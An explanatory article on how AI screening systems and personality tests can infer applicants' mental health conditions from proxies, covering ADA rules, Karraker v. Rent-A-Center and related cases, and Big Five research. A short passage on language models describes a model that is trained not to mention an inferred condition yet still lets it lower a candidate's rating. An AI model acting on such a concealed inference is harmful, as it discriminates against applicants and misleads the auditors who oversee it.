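# Preventing AI systems from inferring mental health conditions through proxies

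## What is a mental health proxy, and what does the law protect?

An AI system can estimate whether a person has, or once had, a psychiatric condition from data that don't mention one, such as how they write, how they answer a personality questionnaire, or what is missing from their work history. The same problem arose in US employment law before AI, when employers began giving personality tests to job applicants. The legal rules are still most specific in hiring.

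Suppose an applicant for an office job discloses nothing about her health. On the employer's questionnaire, she disagrees that she rarely feels low. Her cover letter is a little flat and uses the word "I" more than most. Her CV has a two-year gap. Each of these is weak evidence of depression on its own. She might have spent the two years raising children or studying, for example, or lost her job when a firm closed. But if each item is somewhat more common among people who have had depression than among others, each one raises the odds that she has had it.

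Bayes's rule gives the size of the shift. It multiplies the odds before any clue is seen by a likelihood ratio for each clue, which is how many times more common the clue is among people with the condition than among people without it. In an invented example, one applicant in five has had depression, so the starting odds are 1 to 4, and the ratios are 1.5 for the questionnaire, 1.3 for the letter and 2 for the gap. Their product is 3.9, so the odds become 3.9 to 4, and three weak clues have raised the probability from 20% to about 49%. This calculation assumes that the clues are independent among people with the condition and among people without it. That probably overstates the shift, since a gloomy answer and a gloomy letter may be the same clue counted twice. Even at 49%, a system that labelled every applicant with these three clues as having had depression would be wrong about half the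 time.

The answers, the letter's style and the gap are *proxies*, pieces of information that are not themselves about a protected trait but are statistically associated with it. Her history of depression, if she has one, is a *latent attribute*, a fact about a person that is not stated in the data but can be estimated from it. Estimating it from other data about her is *attribute inference*. A proxy can also be a good qualification. An employer can learn about both experience and health from a work history, and the two uses cannot be cleanly separated.

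In *Pre-Employment Personality Tests, Algorithmic Bias, and the Americans with Disabilities Act*, the legal scholar Kelly Cahill Timmons argues that personality questionnaires used in hiring are likely to harm people with mental disabilities. Most modern tests are based on the Five Factor Model, which describes personality by five broad traits, and psychologists have found correlations between those traits and various mental disabilities. Test vendors reply that they have no data on such harm because the law forbids asking applicants about disability. Timmons answers that vendors are free to study it outside hiring.

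### Four events that people confuse

Complaints that a system "knows" about someone's depression conflate four things. The system may hold the data, as when the employer's database contains the two-year gap. It may draw the inference by computing an estimate from the gap and the other data, whether that estimate is a labelled field or an unlabelled pattern among numbers. It may state the inference where a person can read it, such as in a report, a chat reply or a note on file. Or it may act on the inference, letting the estimate change what happens to her.

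Any of these can happen without the next. A manager may look at the gap, suspect depression and hire her anyway. A language model trained never to mention mental health may still give her a lower rating, so a promise that it won't mention an inference doesn't guarantee that it won't use one. A crude rule that rejects anyone out of work for more than twelve months doesn't estimate anyone's health, but its effect can look like acting on such an estimate. If the gap is a proxy for depression, the rule will reject a larger share of people who have had depression than of people who haven't.

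### Who the Americans with Disabilities Act covers

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) bars employers with 15 or more workers from discriminating against qualified people on the basis of disability. Under the Act, codified in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, a person counts as disabled if they have a physical or mental impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, have a record of such an impairment, or are "regarded as" having an impairment. Major life activities include sleeping, concentrating, thinking and working.

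Congress widened this definition in 2008, after the Supreme Court had narrowed it. Courts must now disregard the benefits of medication when they decide how limiting an impairment is. A condition that comes and goes, or is in remission, counts if it would be substantially limiting when active. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the Act against private employers, went further in its regulations. *Part 1630* lists major depressive disorder, bipolar disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder, obsessive compulsive disorder and schizophrenia among the conditions that should easily qualify. So if the applicant was ill for those two years and has since recovered, the Act very probably still covers her.

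The law also covers her if she was never ill but an employer "regards" her as disabled. An employer does this when it takes a prohibited action, such as refusing to hire her, because of an actual or perceived impairment. She need not show that the impairment limits her, or that anyone thought it did. The exception is for impairments that are both transitory (lasting six months or less) and minor. The employer has to prove both objectively, so a sincere belief that the problem was short and mild is no defence. An employer that read a two-year gap as two years of depression would struggle to prove that the impairment was transitory.

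This part of the definition makes false inferences a legal matter. But an employer owes no reasonable accommodation (an adjustment to the job or to the hiring process) to a person who is covered only because others regard her as disabled, and she still has to prove that the perceived impairment was the reason for the rejection. That may be harder when the rejection came from a score, because there may be no written evidence such as a manager's email. Proof is difficult even without software. In *Depression, PTSD, & Other Mental Health Conditions in the Workplace*, a leaflet for workers, the EEOC warns that discrimination before a job offer is "very hard to prove".

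### What an employer may ask, and when

Congress set different rules for hiring before and after a conditional job offer. Before the offer, the U.S. Code bars an employer from conducting a medical examination or asking whether an applicant has a disability or how severe it is, but the employer may ask whether she can do the job. The EEOC explains in its *Enforcement Guidance* (1995) that these limits exist because employers used to collect medical details along with other information, so a rejected applicant could not tell whether she had been turned down for her illness or her skills.

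The ban therefore applies to getting the information, whatever the employer does with it afterwards. An employer that gives a medical test before making a job offer breaks the rule even if it promises to look at the results only after the offer. An employer also may not ask a third party a question it could not ask the applicant, which matters when the third party is a software vendor. Any applicant, disabled or not, can bring a claim under this rule, according to the EEOC, which cites three federal appeals courts.

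The EEOC treats a question as disability-related if it "is likely to elicit information about a disability". A question with many possible answers, only some of which touch on disability, is allowed. An employer may ask an applicant how many days she missed in her last job, because she might have had trouble with childcare, but not how many days she was sick. The agency defines a *medical examination* as any test or procedure that "seeks information" about a person's health or about physical or mental impairments. In its two hypothetical examples, a test is medical if it shows whether applicants have traits that lead to identifying excessive anxiety or depression, but not if it is designed and used only to show whether an applicant is likely to lie.

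Proxies fit this scheme badly. A question about the two-year gap is lawful because it has many possible answers unrelated to health, and a request for a cover letter is lawful too. The guidance covers each question or test separately, and it was written before anyone expected an employer to combine hundreds of lawful answers into something close to a diagnosis. One could argue that combining them is itself a test that seeks health information, but it is unclear whether "seeks" refers to what the employer wants or what the test reveals. A federal appeals court had to address that question in 2005 in *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center*, a case about a paper personality test.

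The rules are much looser after a conditional job offer. The employer may then require a medical examination, including psychiatric questions, as long as it treats everyone entering the same job category the same way. The examination need not relate to the job, but the employer must keep the results confidential, in medical files separate from ordinary personnel records. Once the person starts work, any examination or disability question must be job-related and consistent with business necessity, except in voluntary health programmes. According to the EEOC, this means in practice that the employer needs objective evidence that the worker may be unable to do the job or may pose a safety risk.

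### The screen-out rule and its defence

The ban on medical questions does not cover non-medical criteria that happen to exclude disabled people, but a separate provision of the U.S. Code, the *screen-out* rule, does. An employer may not use a test or other selection criterion that excludes, or tends to exclude, "an individual with a disability" or a group of disabled people, unless the employer shows that the criterion is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity. This provision applies regardless of intent or inference, so the crude twelve-month rule is open to challenge even though no person or software estimated anyone's health.

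The words "an individual" help applicants, who will rarely have statistics on how a vendor's test treats people with depression. Timmons argues that when group statistics don't exist, an applicant should be able to bring a claim about the test's effect on her alone.

Besides job-relatedness and business necessity, the U.S. Code requires an employer defending the criterion to show that reasonable accommodation could not have solved the problem. For a penalty on work gaps, the employer might have to show why it could not have let the applicant explain the gap. For personality tests, Timmons suggests that applicants ask for an alternative test or for permission to skip the test. But an applicant who asks for an accommodation reveals that she has a condition, which is what the test might have exposed. If her need is not obvious, the employer may also ask her for documentation.

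The general idea that someone can be liable for effects they did not intend faces opposition in Washington. In June, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), a Justice Department office that gives legal advice, concluded that the EEOC's reading of the corresponding rule in Title VII is unconstitutional. Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act that serves as the main federal law on race and sex discrimination at work. The opinion does not address the ADA, but employers facing a screen-out claim will probably try to use its reasoning.

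### How an application becomes a score

A *screening system* is software that scores, ranks or rejects job applicants. The Justice Department's *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Disability Discrimination in Hiring* (2022) describes tools that score CVs, run online games and personality assessments, and analyse faces and voices in video interviews.

The simplest kind works like this. The software splits the application into fields such as job titles, dates and questionnaire answers, and turns each field into a number. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

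score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is a fact about the applicant, each w is the weight on that fact, and b is a constant. If x₁ is months out of work and its weight is −0.5, a two-year gap lowers the score by 12 points. The employer then interviews everyone who scores above a cut-off, or the top twenty.

Sometimes a person sets the weights by hand, but more often the developer fits them to past data, choosing the weights that best reproduce some earlier result, such as which employees got good reviews. Some tools compare applicants with an employer's current successful staff, and the Justice Department points out that people with disabilities may be missing from that staff because employers have historically excluded them. If hardly any of the top performers have a long gap, the fitted weight on gaps may be negative, even if nobody involved was thinking about depression. The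 Department treats an employer's use of another company's discriminatory tool as the employer's own violation.

### What happens inside a language model

A newer kind of screening system gives a language model the whole application, the job description, and an instruction to rate the candidate. An auditor has no list of fields or table of weights to inspect.

The model breaks the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. Each layer updates every vector, partly by mixing in information from other tokens, so that the vector for "2021" in a CV comes to reflect the job that ended that year and the gap that followed. These intermediate numbers are the model's *activations*. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability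 for every token it could produce next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

So the model processes the entire application through all its layers before it produces the first word of the rating. The developer trained the model to predict text well, and in human writing, long absences, low mood and talk of recovery tend to appear together. Activations that capture this pattern improve prediction, so a model may well form them, even though no engineer asked for them and none is labelled "depression". The architecture allows this, but experiments are needed to establish whether a given model does it for a given applicant, and how accurately. The model computes both the rating and any remark about the applicant's health from the same activations, and a developer can train it to stop making the remark while the rating still depends on the activations that produced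 it.

### Why deleting the word does not delete the information

Filtering the word "depression" out of every application before the system reads it may not stop the system from inferring the condition. The filter changes nothing for the applicant with the two-year gap, who never used the word. If another applicant wrote that she took two years off to recover from depression, the filtered text still shows that she took two years off to recover from something, and language models are trained to fill in missing words. If the filter leaves a visible blank, that also suggests something sensitive was removed.

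In the terms of the earlier arithmetic, the filter strikes out one likelihood ratio and leaves the others to multiply as before. Deleting the word would remove the information only if everything left in the application were statistically independent of the condition, so that

P(depression | the rest of the application) = P(depression)

To prevent the inference, an engineer would also have to delete the gap, the questionnaire answers, and probably much of the letter. The employer may lawfully read most of that material, and the applicant uses it to show that she can do the job.

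## Why did a US court treat a personality test as a medical examination?

In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit ruled that an employer had given its staff a medical examination by requiring them to take a personality test. No psychologist interpreted the answers, and the employer insisted that it had no interest in anyone's mental health. The court gave little weight to the employer's purpose and focused on what the test could reveal and whom it would probably exclude. For this reason, lawyers still cite the case when an employer measures something that is only correlated with illness.

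### The test and the cut-off

The brothers Steven, Michael and Christopher Karraker worked for Rent-A-Center, a chain of rent-to-own furniture and appliance stores. Anyone who wanted a management job there had to take the APT Management Trainee-Executive Profile, a set of nine written tests covering mathematics, language, interests and personality. It included 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), originally developed in the 1930s to help diagnose psychiatric disorders.

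Job applicants had to mark statements true or false, among them "I commonly hear voices without knowing where they are coming from" and "My soul sometimes leaves my body". Their answers produced scores on eight scales, including depression, hysteria, paranoia and mania.

The vendor scored the nine tests together and counted each applicant's "weighted deviations". Rent-A-Center would not consider anyone with more than 12 for promotion, so MMPI answers alone could disqualify a person. All three brothers had more than 12. They sued on behalf of the employees of 106 Rent-A-Center stores in Illinois, arguing that the company had broken the ADA's ban on medical examinations before a job offer.

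### The employer's defence

Rent-A-Center replied that it had measured only personality. Its expert, the clinical psychologist Colin Koransky, testified that each MMPI scale measures something almost everyone has to some extent. The depression scale, for instance, measures unhappiness, pessimism, fatigue and worry, and a score on it is not a diagnosis of clinical depression.

Koransky also explained that the test has more than one scoring protocol. A clinician uses a clinical protocol to form an impression of a patient's symptoms. An employer can use a "vocational" protocol, which reports traits of interest to a company but does not indicate when a score is high enough to be a possible symptom of psychiatric illness.

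This persuaded the U.S. District Court for the Central District of Illinois in its 2004 opinion in *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center*. The judge found that Rent-A-Center had used the vocational protocol and that no psychologist had interpreted the results to diagnose anyone, and concluded that the test was therefore not a medical examination. The Karrakers argued that there was no evidence of vocational scoring, but the appeals court later decided that it made no difference whether the test had been scored that way.

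Vocational scoring kept the word "symptom" out of the report, but the answers still counted towards the total used to decide who could be promoted. Although the protocol may have prevented the company from stating an inference about someone's health, the company could still act on the same information.

### Seven factors and three examples

Both courts relied on the EEOC's guidance to work out what a medical examination is. In its *Enforcement Guidance on Disability-Related Inquiries and Medical Examinations of Employees* (2000), the EEOC lists seven factors:

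1. whether a health care professional gives the test;
2. whether a health care professional interprets it;
3. whether its designers meant it to reveal an impairment or the state of someone's health;
4. whether it is invasive;
5. whether it measures how someone performs a task, or how their body responds to performing it;
6. whether it normally takes place in a medical setting;
7. whether it involves medical equipment.

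Several factors usually matter together, but one may be enough. The EEOC adds that psychological tests designed to identify a mental disorder are medical, while tests of "personality traits such as honesty, preferences, and habits" generally are not. The district court thought only the third factor was in dispute.

The appeals court cited the EEOC's earlier guidance from 1995 for this list, but it left out that version's eighth question, about whether the employer is trying to find out about the applicant's health. That question was the most favourable to an employer with innocent motives, so it could have helped Rent-A-Center. The company might still have lost, since the 1995 guidance also allows a single factor to settle the matter.

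Two of the EEOC's three example tests are simple. A test for anxiety and depression is medical, and a test for lying is not. The third example is close to the Karrakers' case. An employer uses a test designed to reveal mental illness but says it only wants to learn about people's tastes and habits. A psychologist interprets the results, and clinicians routinely use the same test to help make a diagnosis. The EEOC treats this test as medical despite the employer's stated purpose.

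Rent-A-Center's use of the MMPI matched this example, except that no psychologist interpreted the results. The district court considered that difference decisive, but the Seventh Circuit did not.

### Lost keys and the paranoia scale

On appeal, Rent-A-Center argued that the MMPI captured only a "state of mood", and that someone might score high for depression because he had lost his keys that morning or his baseball team had lost. The judges asked why a company would refuse to promote a person for that. They reasoned that either the test was a very poor way to choose managers, or its designers had meant it to measure more than a passing mood.

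A questionnaire might also measure a lasting trait, such as a gloomy or suspicious temperament, that is neither a passing mood nor an illness. Sellers of modern personality tests would presumably describe their products this way. Rent-A-Center's expert came close to this description, but the company's talk of lost keys made its position much easier to dismiss.

The court then turned to the MMPI's paranoia (Pa) scale. Koransky had said that the scale does not diagnose any disorder, and that a high score is only one of several symptoms that may contribute to a diagnosis of paranoid personality disorder. The judges accepted that a high score does not necessarily mean that someone has the disorder, but they thought that someone with the disorder would likely score high. That person, whom the court took to be protected by the ADA, could then lose any chance of promotion because of the score. So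 the test probably kept people with disorders out of management, regardless of who scored it or what the company intended.

Koransky's evidence concerned the chance that a high scorer has the disorder, while the court's argument concerned the chance that someone with the disorder scores high. The first probability can be low even when the second is high, particularly when the disorder is rare.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 applicants have paranoid personality disorder, and that 80% of them score high, against 10% of everyone else. (These figures are invented.) Then 16 people with the disorder and 98 people without it score high:

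P(disorder | high score) = 16 / (16 + 98) ≈ 14%

P(high score | disorder) = 16 / 20 = 80%

About six in seven people with a high score would not have the disorder, but an employer that rejected high scorers would still exclude four-fifths of the people who have it and only a tenth of those who don't. The employer can therefore truthfully say that its test doesn't diagnose anybody, even though using it shuts out most of the people with a particular diagnosis.

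The court had no figures like these. It wrote that a high score "seems likely" for someone with the disorder, and did not calculate how many of the 12 permitted deviations a high Pa score would use up. The assumption was reasonable for the MMPI, because clinicians would have no use for a paranoia scale if people with paranoid disorders did not tend to score high on it. For a test with no clinical history, someone would have to supply data linking high scores to a disorder.

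### Design and effect

The court gave two reasons for classing the MMPI as a medical examination. Its designers had meant it, at least partly, to detect mental illness, and its use made people with a mental disability less likely to get a job or promotion. The judges did not explain whether either reason would have been enough alone.

The MMPI's design alone would probably have been enough to make it a medical examination. The court wrote that the case "largely turns on" whether the test is designed to reveal a mental impairment, and the EEOC allows a single factor to decide whether a test is medical. The ADA also bans conducting the examination itself, so it would be strange to require proof that someone lost a job because of it. EEOC lawyers had already classed the MMPI as medical in the agency's informal letter on medical examinations (2001), though their reason was that psychologists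 both designed it and use it to find mental disorders.

A test's effect alone is a much weaker ground for calling it a medical examination. Almost any selection rule will hurt the prospects of people with some disorder. A test of punctuality may exclude more people with depression, and a test of calmness under pressure more people with anxiety disorders. If that made a test medical, the EEOC's exemption for ordinary traits would mean very little. The ADA already deals with such effects through its screen-out rule, which lets an employer defend a criterion as job-related and necessary. Employers have no such defence for a medical examination before a job offer, so treating every harmful effect as proof of a medical examination would take that defence away.

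The best reading is that the court discussed the test's effect in order to answer the employer's argument. Rent-A-Center had argued that its scoring method changed the nature of the test, and the court replied that a person with a disorder would lose the promotion under either method. Commentators differ on this, however. In *The ADA and Personality Testing*, a law journal post that supports the decision, Thomas Ritzert treats a questionnaire as a medical examination if it is designed to reveal impairments *or* has the effect of excluding people with disorders.

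Ritzert also cites a 2007 article by Scott Kramer, who thought the court's approach was too broad. Kramer argued that employers have a legitimate interest in people's tastes, habits and personality, and that only tests used in the medical community should count as medical examinations. His rule would be easier to apply, and the MMPI would presumably still count as a medical examination. But a company could build a questionnaire that detected depression as well as the MMPI does, sell it only to employers, and avoid the ban.

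### What the case did not decide

Rent-A-Center did not contest several points that another employer might. The Karrakers already worked for the company, and the ADA's rules on examinations are looser for existing staff, but both sides agreed to treat the tests as pre-employment because people took them to get new positions. The EEOC likewise considers an employee who competes for a different job with the same employer to be an applicant, though the court did not have to rule on this question.

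Rent-A-Center also did not argue that the MMPI was job-related and necessary for its business, so the judges never examined evidence on whether the test predicted who would manage a shop well. They supposed that the company left this argument out because it wanted a clear finding that the ADA did not regulate the test at all.

The brothers lost their other claims on appeal. Steven Karraker's claim about being passed over for promotion failed because he missed the 300-day limit for filing a charge with the EEOC. The only promotion he wanted had gone to someone else in March 1999, more than two years before he filed.

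The privacy claim failed too. Under Illinois law, the brothers had to show that private facts about them had become public and that a reasonable person would find this highly offensive. The company kept the results in ordinary personnel files, in a cabinet locked only at night, and sent photocopies to regional managers. Michael testified that a manager had discussed other employees' results with him and remarked on someone worshipping the devil. Christopher's store manager told a group of staff that Christopher was high-strung and should drink less coffee. The district court found that the remarks about other people did not help the brothers' own claims and that the remarks about Christopher were too mild. The appeals court agreed that the possibility of someone seeing results in a fax machine or a file was not enough. A test can therefore be an unlawful medical examination even when careless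 handling of the results isn't an invasion of privacy.

The practical result was modest. Rent-A-Center had already stopped using the MMPI in 2000. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center Inc*, the district court ordered the company in August 2005 to find and remove all scores and narrative reports from its facilities, and not to consider them in decisions about its Illinois employees. Steven Karraker received $5,000. After a second appeal over whether the brothers counted as having won, the company also had to pay about $155,000 in legal fees and costs.

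### Rulings that point the other way

Before *Karraker*, people who challenged personality tests under the ADA usually lost. Jennifer Gonzales-Frisbie's *Personality Tests in Jeopardy* (2006) describes several of these cases. The most useful comparison is *Thompson v. Borg-Warner*, which a federal court in California decided in 1996.

Borg-Warner used a survey called PASS-III to help choose security guards. Applicants marked 100 statements "yes", "no" or with a question mark, and the survey rated them on alienation, trustworthiness and attitudes to drugs. Thompson pointed out that the survey's own materials linked alienated attitudes to emotional instability. But the court found no evidence that "emotional instability", as the survey measured it, was itself a disability or could lead to identifying one. In its view, the ADA does not stop employers from rejecting people for traits they regard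 as personal flaws.

*Thompson* and *Karraker* are compatible if the legal question is what a test was designed to do, because Thompson had no evidence that PASS-III was designed to find mental illness. They are harder to reconcile if a test's effect is enough, because people with certain disorders may well be more likely to come across as alienated, just as people with paranoid personality disorder are likely to score high on a paranoia scale. But the California court ruled on the evidence it had, and an applicant with studies linking the survey's scores to diagnoses would have a better case than Thompson did.

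In *Barnes v. Cochran*, also from 1996, a Florida court did find an unlawful medical examination. A sheriff's office had sent an applicant to a psychologist for a "clinical evaluation" before making an offer. The psychologist gave him five tests, including the MMPI, and read his medical records. The applicant still lost because the court concluded that the office would have lawfully rejected him if it had held the evaluation after an offer. A year later, in *Varnagis v. City of Chicago*, police applicants who had taken a revised version of the test, the MMPI-2, lost because they had not shown that they were disabled. According to Ritzert, most appeals courts that have since considered whether applicants must show a disability have decided that they need not, and the Seventh Circuit did not consider whether the Karrakers had one.

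*Karraker* is most often contrasted with the Eighth Circuit's *Miller v. City of Springfield* (1998). Robin Miller had been a police officer in Texas for ten years and was working as an emergency dispatcher in Springfield, Missouri, when she applied to join the city's police. The city rejected her because she scored 66 on the MMPI-2's depression scale, which indicated above-normal depression.

She argued first that the city regarded her as disabled. The court answered that the city could not have thought her unable to work, because she was working for it at the time. She also argued that the test had unlawfully screened her out. The court held that she could not bring that claim without a disability, and that in any case, appropriate psychological screening is job-related and consistent with business necessity when a city is choosing police recruits.

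The two appeals courts did not split in the strict sense of answering the same question differently, because the Eighth Circuit never considered whether the MMPI-2 is a medical examination. They also do not clearly disagree about who may sue. Ritzert, who does see a split, lists the Eighth Circuit in a footnote among the courts that let people without a disability challenge a medical examination before a job offer. He argues that the Eighth Circuit ignored the ban on such examinations and applied the looser rule for examinations after an offer. That criticism is fair, because the regulation the court quoted concerns examinations after an offer.

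The court in *Miller* required the plaintiff to show that the city thought her limited in her ability to work generally, but Congress removed that requirement in 2008. A rejection based on a depression score would therefore be easier to challenge today, although a police force could still argue that it needs psychological screening.

### Two disputes over Target's tests

A California case shows that job applicants can challenge the same kind of questionnaire without calling it medical. In *Soroka v. Dayton Hudson*, applicants for security jobs at Target stores objected to a test called Psychscreen. Art Gutman writes in *Target Agrees to 2.8 Million Dollar Settlement with EEOC* that the test combined items from the MMPI and the California Psychological Inventory, and that the applicants complained mainly about questions on sex and religion. He adds that both questionnaires also contain items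 about past or current psychological problems, which the applicants did not challenge.

In 1991, a California appeals court sided with the applicants under the state constitution's right to privacy, which applies to private employers. The decision is not precedent, because the state's supreme court took up the case and the parties then settled. The appeals court's approach was quite different from the one in *Karraker*. A privacy claim of this kind depends on how intrusive the questions are and whether the employer has a good enough reason to ask them. It would do little for an applicant who had answered only bland questions, even if the combined answers revealed a lot.

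Target faced a second dispute in 2015, this time under the ADA. It agreed to pay $2.8 million after an investigation by the EEOC. The EEOC (2015) found reasonable cause to believe that three of Target's former assessments disproportionately screened out applicants for professional jobs by race and sex. It also concluded that an assessment performed by psychologists was an unlawful medical examination (Associated Press, *Target Corp. To Pay $2.8M Discrimination Settlement*). According to Fortune (2015), psychologists asked the questions and interpreted the answers, and Target used summaries of the interviews in hiring.

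The first two of the EEOC's factors, which concern who gives and interprets the test, counted against Target, whereas Rent-A-Center could say that no psychologist had read anyone's answers. According to the EEOC's 2001 letter, a psychologist's involvement does not by itself make a test medical, so the assessment's content or purpose must also have mattered. The agency did not publicly name the assessment, and it is hard to learn more from the case. No court tested the finding. Target denied the allegations and had already stopped using the assessments, according to Chain Store Age's article *Target to pay millions in hiring discrimination case*.

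### Whether later courts have followed *Karraker*

The clearest support came from the Sixth Circuit's 2012 decision in *Kroll v. White Lake Ambulance Authority*. An ambulance service told Emily Kroll, an emergency medical technician, to get psychological counselling after an affair with a colleague led to trouble at work. She refused and lost her job. The law firm Littler (2012) reports that the court relied on *Karraker*, noting that the Seventh Circuit had found the MMPI to be medical even though no psychologist had scored it and the employer wanted only to measure personality. According to Justia's summary, *Kroll v. White Lake Ambulance Auth* (2014), the district court later ruled for the ambulance service, and the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision too.

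The Sixth Circuit worded the test slightly differently. According to Littler, the court asked whether a procedure is likely to elicit information about a disability, "providing a basis for discriminatory treatment", and held that the employer's intent does not settle the question. This wording may cover more procedures than *Karraker*'s, because an applicant could argue that a questionnaire is likely to elicit such information if the answers reveal enough, even if nobody designed it to.

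But *Kroll* was about counselling, which is much closer to medicine than a typical hiring questionnaire. Neither decision settles whether an employer may measure ordinary traits that are correlated with illness. EEOC staff have generally thought this lawful. Their 2001 letter quotes earlier EEOC guidance that traits and behaviours are not in themselves mental impairments, "although they may be linked to mental impairments", and it allows employers to test applicants for irritability, poor judgment and chronic lateness. The letter is informal and does not bind the agency or a court.

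The EEOC's informal letter on pre-offer medical exams (2003) deals with an even closer case, an employer that wanted to analyse applicants' handwriting. The agency's lawyers explained that asking someone to copy out a passage is not a question about disability, but analysing the result could be a medical examination. They suggested that an employer may test for a quick temper or poor impulse control, but may not use a test designed to show whether slow thinking or an inability to concentrate comes from a mental impairment. They recommended judging tests case by case.

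That distinction depends on what the test's designer intended to find. It gives little protection to a person whose disorder shows up as a quick temper or poor concentration, because the employer can reject her for the trait without asking about its cause. How many people this affects depends on how closely scores on ordinary personality tests correlate with mental disorders.

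## How much does an ordinary personality score reveal about mental health?

Psychologists built most of the personality tests that employers use today to describe how ordinary people differ, rather than for clinical use. The Seventh Circuit called the MMPI medical mainly because of its design, and that reason doesn't obviously apply to these tests. The court's other reason, the test's effect on people with disorders, might still apply. Psychologists have pooled decades of data on how the ordinary traits these tests measure correlate with mental disorders.

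### The five factors

The five-factor model behind most hiring tests, also called the "Big Five", came out of statistics rather than a theory of the mind. Psychologists collected people's responses to trait words and questionnaire statements, and then used factor analysis, a method that looks for answers that rise and fall together. People who call themselves talkative also tend to call themselves energetic and assertive, for instance, so a single number can summarise all three answers. Five such numbers summarise much of the variation in how people describe themselves. *The Relationship between Big Five Personality Traits and Depression* (2024) gives typical adjectives for each:

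- neuroticism: easily upset, not calm;
- extraversion: assertive, energetic, talkative;
- conscientiousness: dependable, orderly, responsible;
- agreeableness: cooperative, good-natured, trusting;
- openness: imaginative, independent-minded, intellectual.

Vendors often reverse the neuroticism scale and call it emotional stability, so that a high score is the desirable one. The NEO-PI-R, a well-known personality questionnaire, has 240 statements such as "I get irritated easily", and people rate their agreement with each on a five-point scale. The scores show how someone compares with other people. The model has no cutoff at which a low score indicates an illness.

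### How far apart the groups are

In *Linking "Big" personality traits to anxiety, depressive, and substance use disorders* (2010), Kotov and colleagues pooled 175 studies of adults to compare the personalities of people with and without these disorders. They expressed each difference as Cohen's d, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary.

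Every diagnostic group scored high on neuroticism, with an average d of 1.65, nearly as large as the gap in height between men and women. Every group also scored low on conscientiousness (−1.01). Many scored low on extraversion, especially people with dysthymic disorder, a long-lasting form of depression (−1.47), and social phobia (−1.31). Substance use disorders were less strongly linked to neuroticism but clearly linked to disinhibition, a tendency to act on impulse (0.72). Agreeableness and openness were largely unrelated to the diagnoses. An employer that scored applicants on calmness, which is low neuroticism, would still learn a good deal about these conditions.

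These gaps are probably larger than those in a typical pool of job applicants. Kotov and colleagues found smaller gaps in samples of the general population than in samples of patients. Many patients are also unwell when they fill in the questionnaire, and someone who is depressed this month will agree that she often feels sad. *Neuroticism's prospective association with mental disorders halves after adjustment for baseline symptoms* (2016) is a meta-analysis of 59 studies that followed a total of 443,313 people over time. The half that remained after adjustment hardly weakened over the years. A high neuroticism score therefore seems to reflect both present or past illness and a lasting disposition towards it.

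A newer study, *Assessing the Overlap of Personality Traits and Internalizing Psychopathology Using Multi-Informant Data* (Soodla, Lehto and colleagues, 2025), found weaker links for the broad traits among 16,226 volunteers in the Estonian Biobank. Each volunteer described their own personality and mental health, and someone who knew them well also rated their personality. The researchers combined the two personality ratings to reduce the errors that come from one person's way of answering. They also corrected for questions that are nearly identical in personality and symptom questionnaires. After these corrections, neuroticism correlated with distress at only 0.29. The strongest correlation for any of the five traits was −0.56, between conscientiousness and inattention.

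A correlation of 0.29 and a d of 1.65 are on different scales, but we can roughly convert one to the other. If distress is normally distributed, the most distressed tenth of people are on average 1.95 standard deviations more distressed than everyone else. Multiplying by 0.29 gives a gap in neuroticism of about 0.57 standard deviations, roughly a third of the 2010 figure of 1.65.

The right number for hiring probably lies between the two. Soodla and colleagues wanted to know whether traits and symptoms are separate, so they had good reason to correct for overlapping questions. An employer's test keeps those questions, so its scores will be more closely tied to symptoms. But few employers are choosing among psychiatric patients, so the higher number is probably too high for hiring.

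The Estonian study also found that answers to individual questions predicted mental health better than the five broad scores did, with a correlation of 0.52 with people's general tendency to have psychological problems. The answers account for about a quarter of the differences in people's risk, according to *Personality Traits Strongly Linked to Mental Health Risks*, Neuroscience News' reprint of the University of Edinburgh's announcement. A screening system that receives every answer therefore has more information about a person's mental health than a manager who sees only the five scores.

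### What a cut-off does to a group

Suppose an employer sets a cut-off that rejects 30% of applicants without a particular disorder, and applicants with the disorder score one standard deviation lower on average. If scores follow a normal distribution, the cut-off is 0.52 standard deviations below the average for applicants without the disorder and 0.48 above the average for those with it. About 32% of applicants with the disorder would pass, compared with 70% of those without it.

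In general, if d is the size of the gap and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x, then

share of the group rejected = Φ(d − 0.52)

The table below shows the results of applying this to the gaps that Kotov and colleagues published. Each row assumes that the employer selects only for the trait that the group tends to lack.

| Trait and group | Gap (d) | Rejected | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
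| People without the disorder | 0 | 30% | 70% |
| Disinhibition, substance use disorders | 0.72 | 58% | 42% |
| Conscientiousness, average of all disorders | 1.01 | 69% | 31% |
| Extraversion, social phobia | 1.31 | 78% | 22% |
| Extraversion, dysthymic disorder | 1.47 | 83% | 17% |
| Neuroticism, average of all disorders | 1.65 | 87% | 13% |

With the gap of 0.57 derived from the Estonian data, the employer would still reject about 52% of the most distressed tenth of applicants.

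The calculation also assumes that scores are equally spread in both groups, but this matters less than the size of the gap. If the spread were 20% wider in the group with the disorder, a gap of one standard deviation would result in 65% of that group being rejected instead of 68%. The other components of the score matter more. If neuroticism makes up half of an applicant's total and the other half is a skill test unrelated to mental health or personality, the gap in the total shrinks from 1.65 to 1.17 standard deviations and the rejection rate falls from 87% to 74%.

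A harder problem is that nobody in these studies was applying for a job, and applicants often give the answers they think an employer wants. The gap in scores between people with and without depression will narrow if those with depression exaggerate their cheerfulness more, because they start from a lower level, and widen if they are less able or willing to exaggerate.

### What a score says about one person

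A large gap between groups doesn't make a score a good diagnosis. Suppose that 10% of applicants have a disorder for which the gap in neuroticism is 1.65. Under the same assumptions, an applicant whose score is x standard deviations above the average for people without the disorder has a likelihood ratio of

exp(dx − d²/2)

For an average score, x is 0 and the ratio is about 0.26, which lowers the probability that she has the disorder from 10% to 3%. A score two standard deviations above average gives a ratio of about 7, which raises the probability from 10% to 44%. With the smaller gap of 0.57, the same high score raises it only to 23%.

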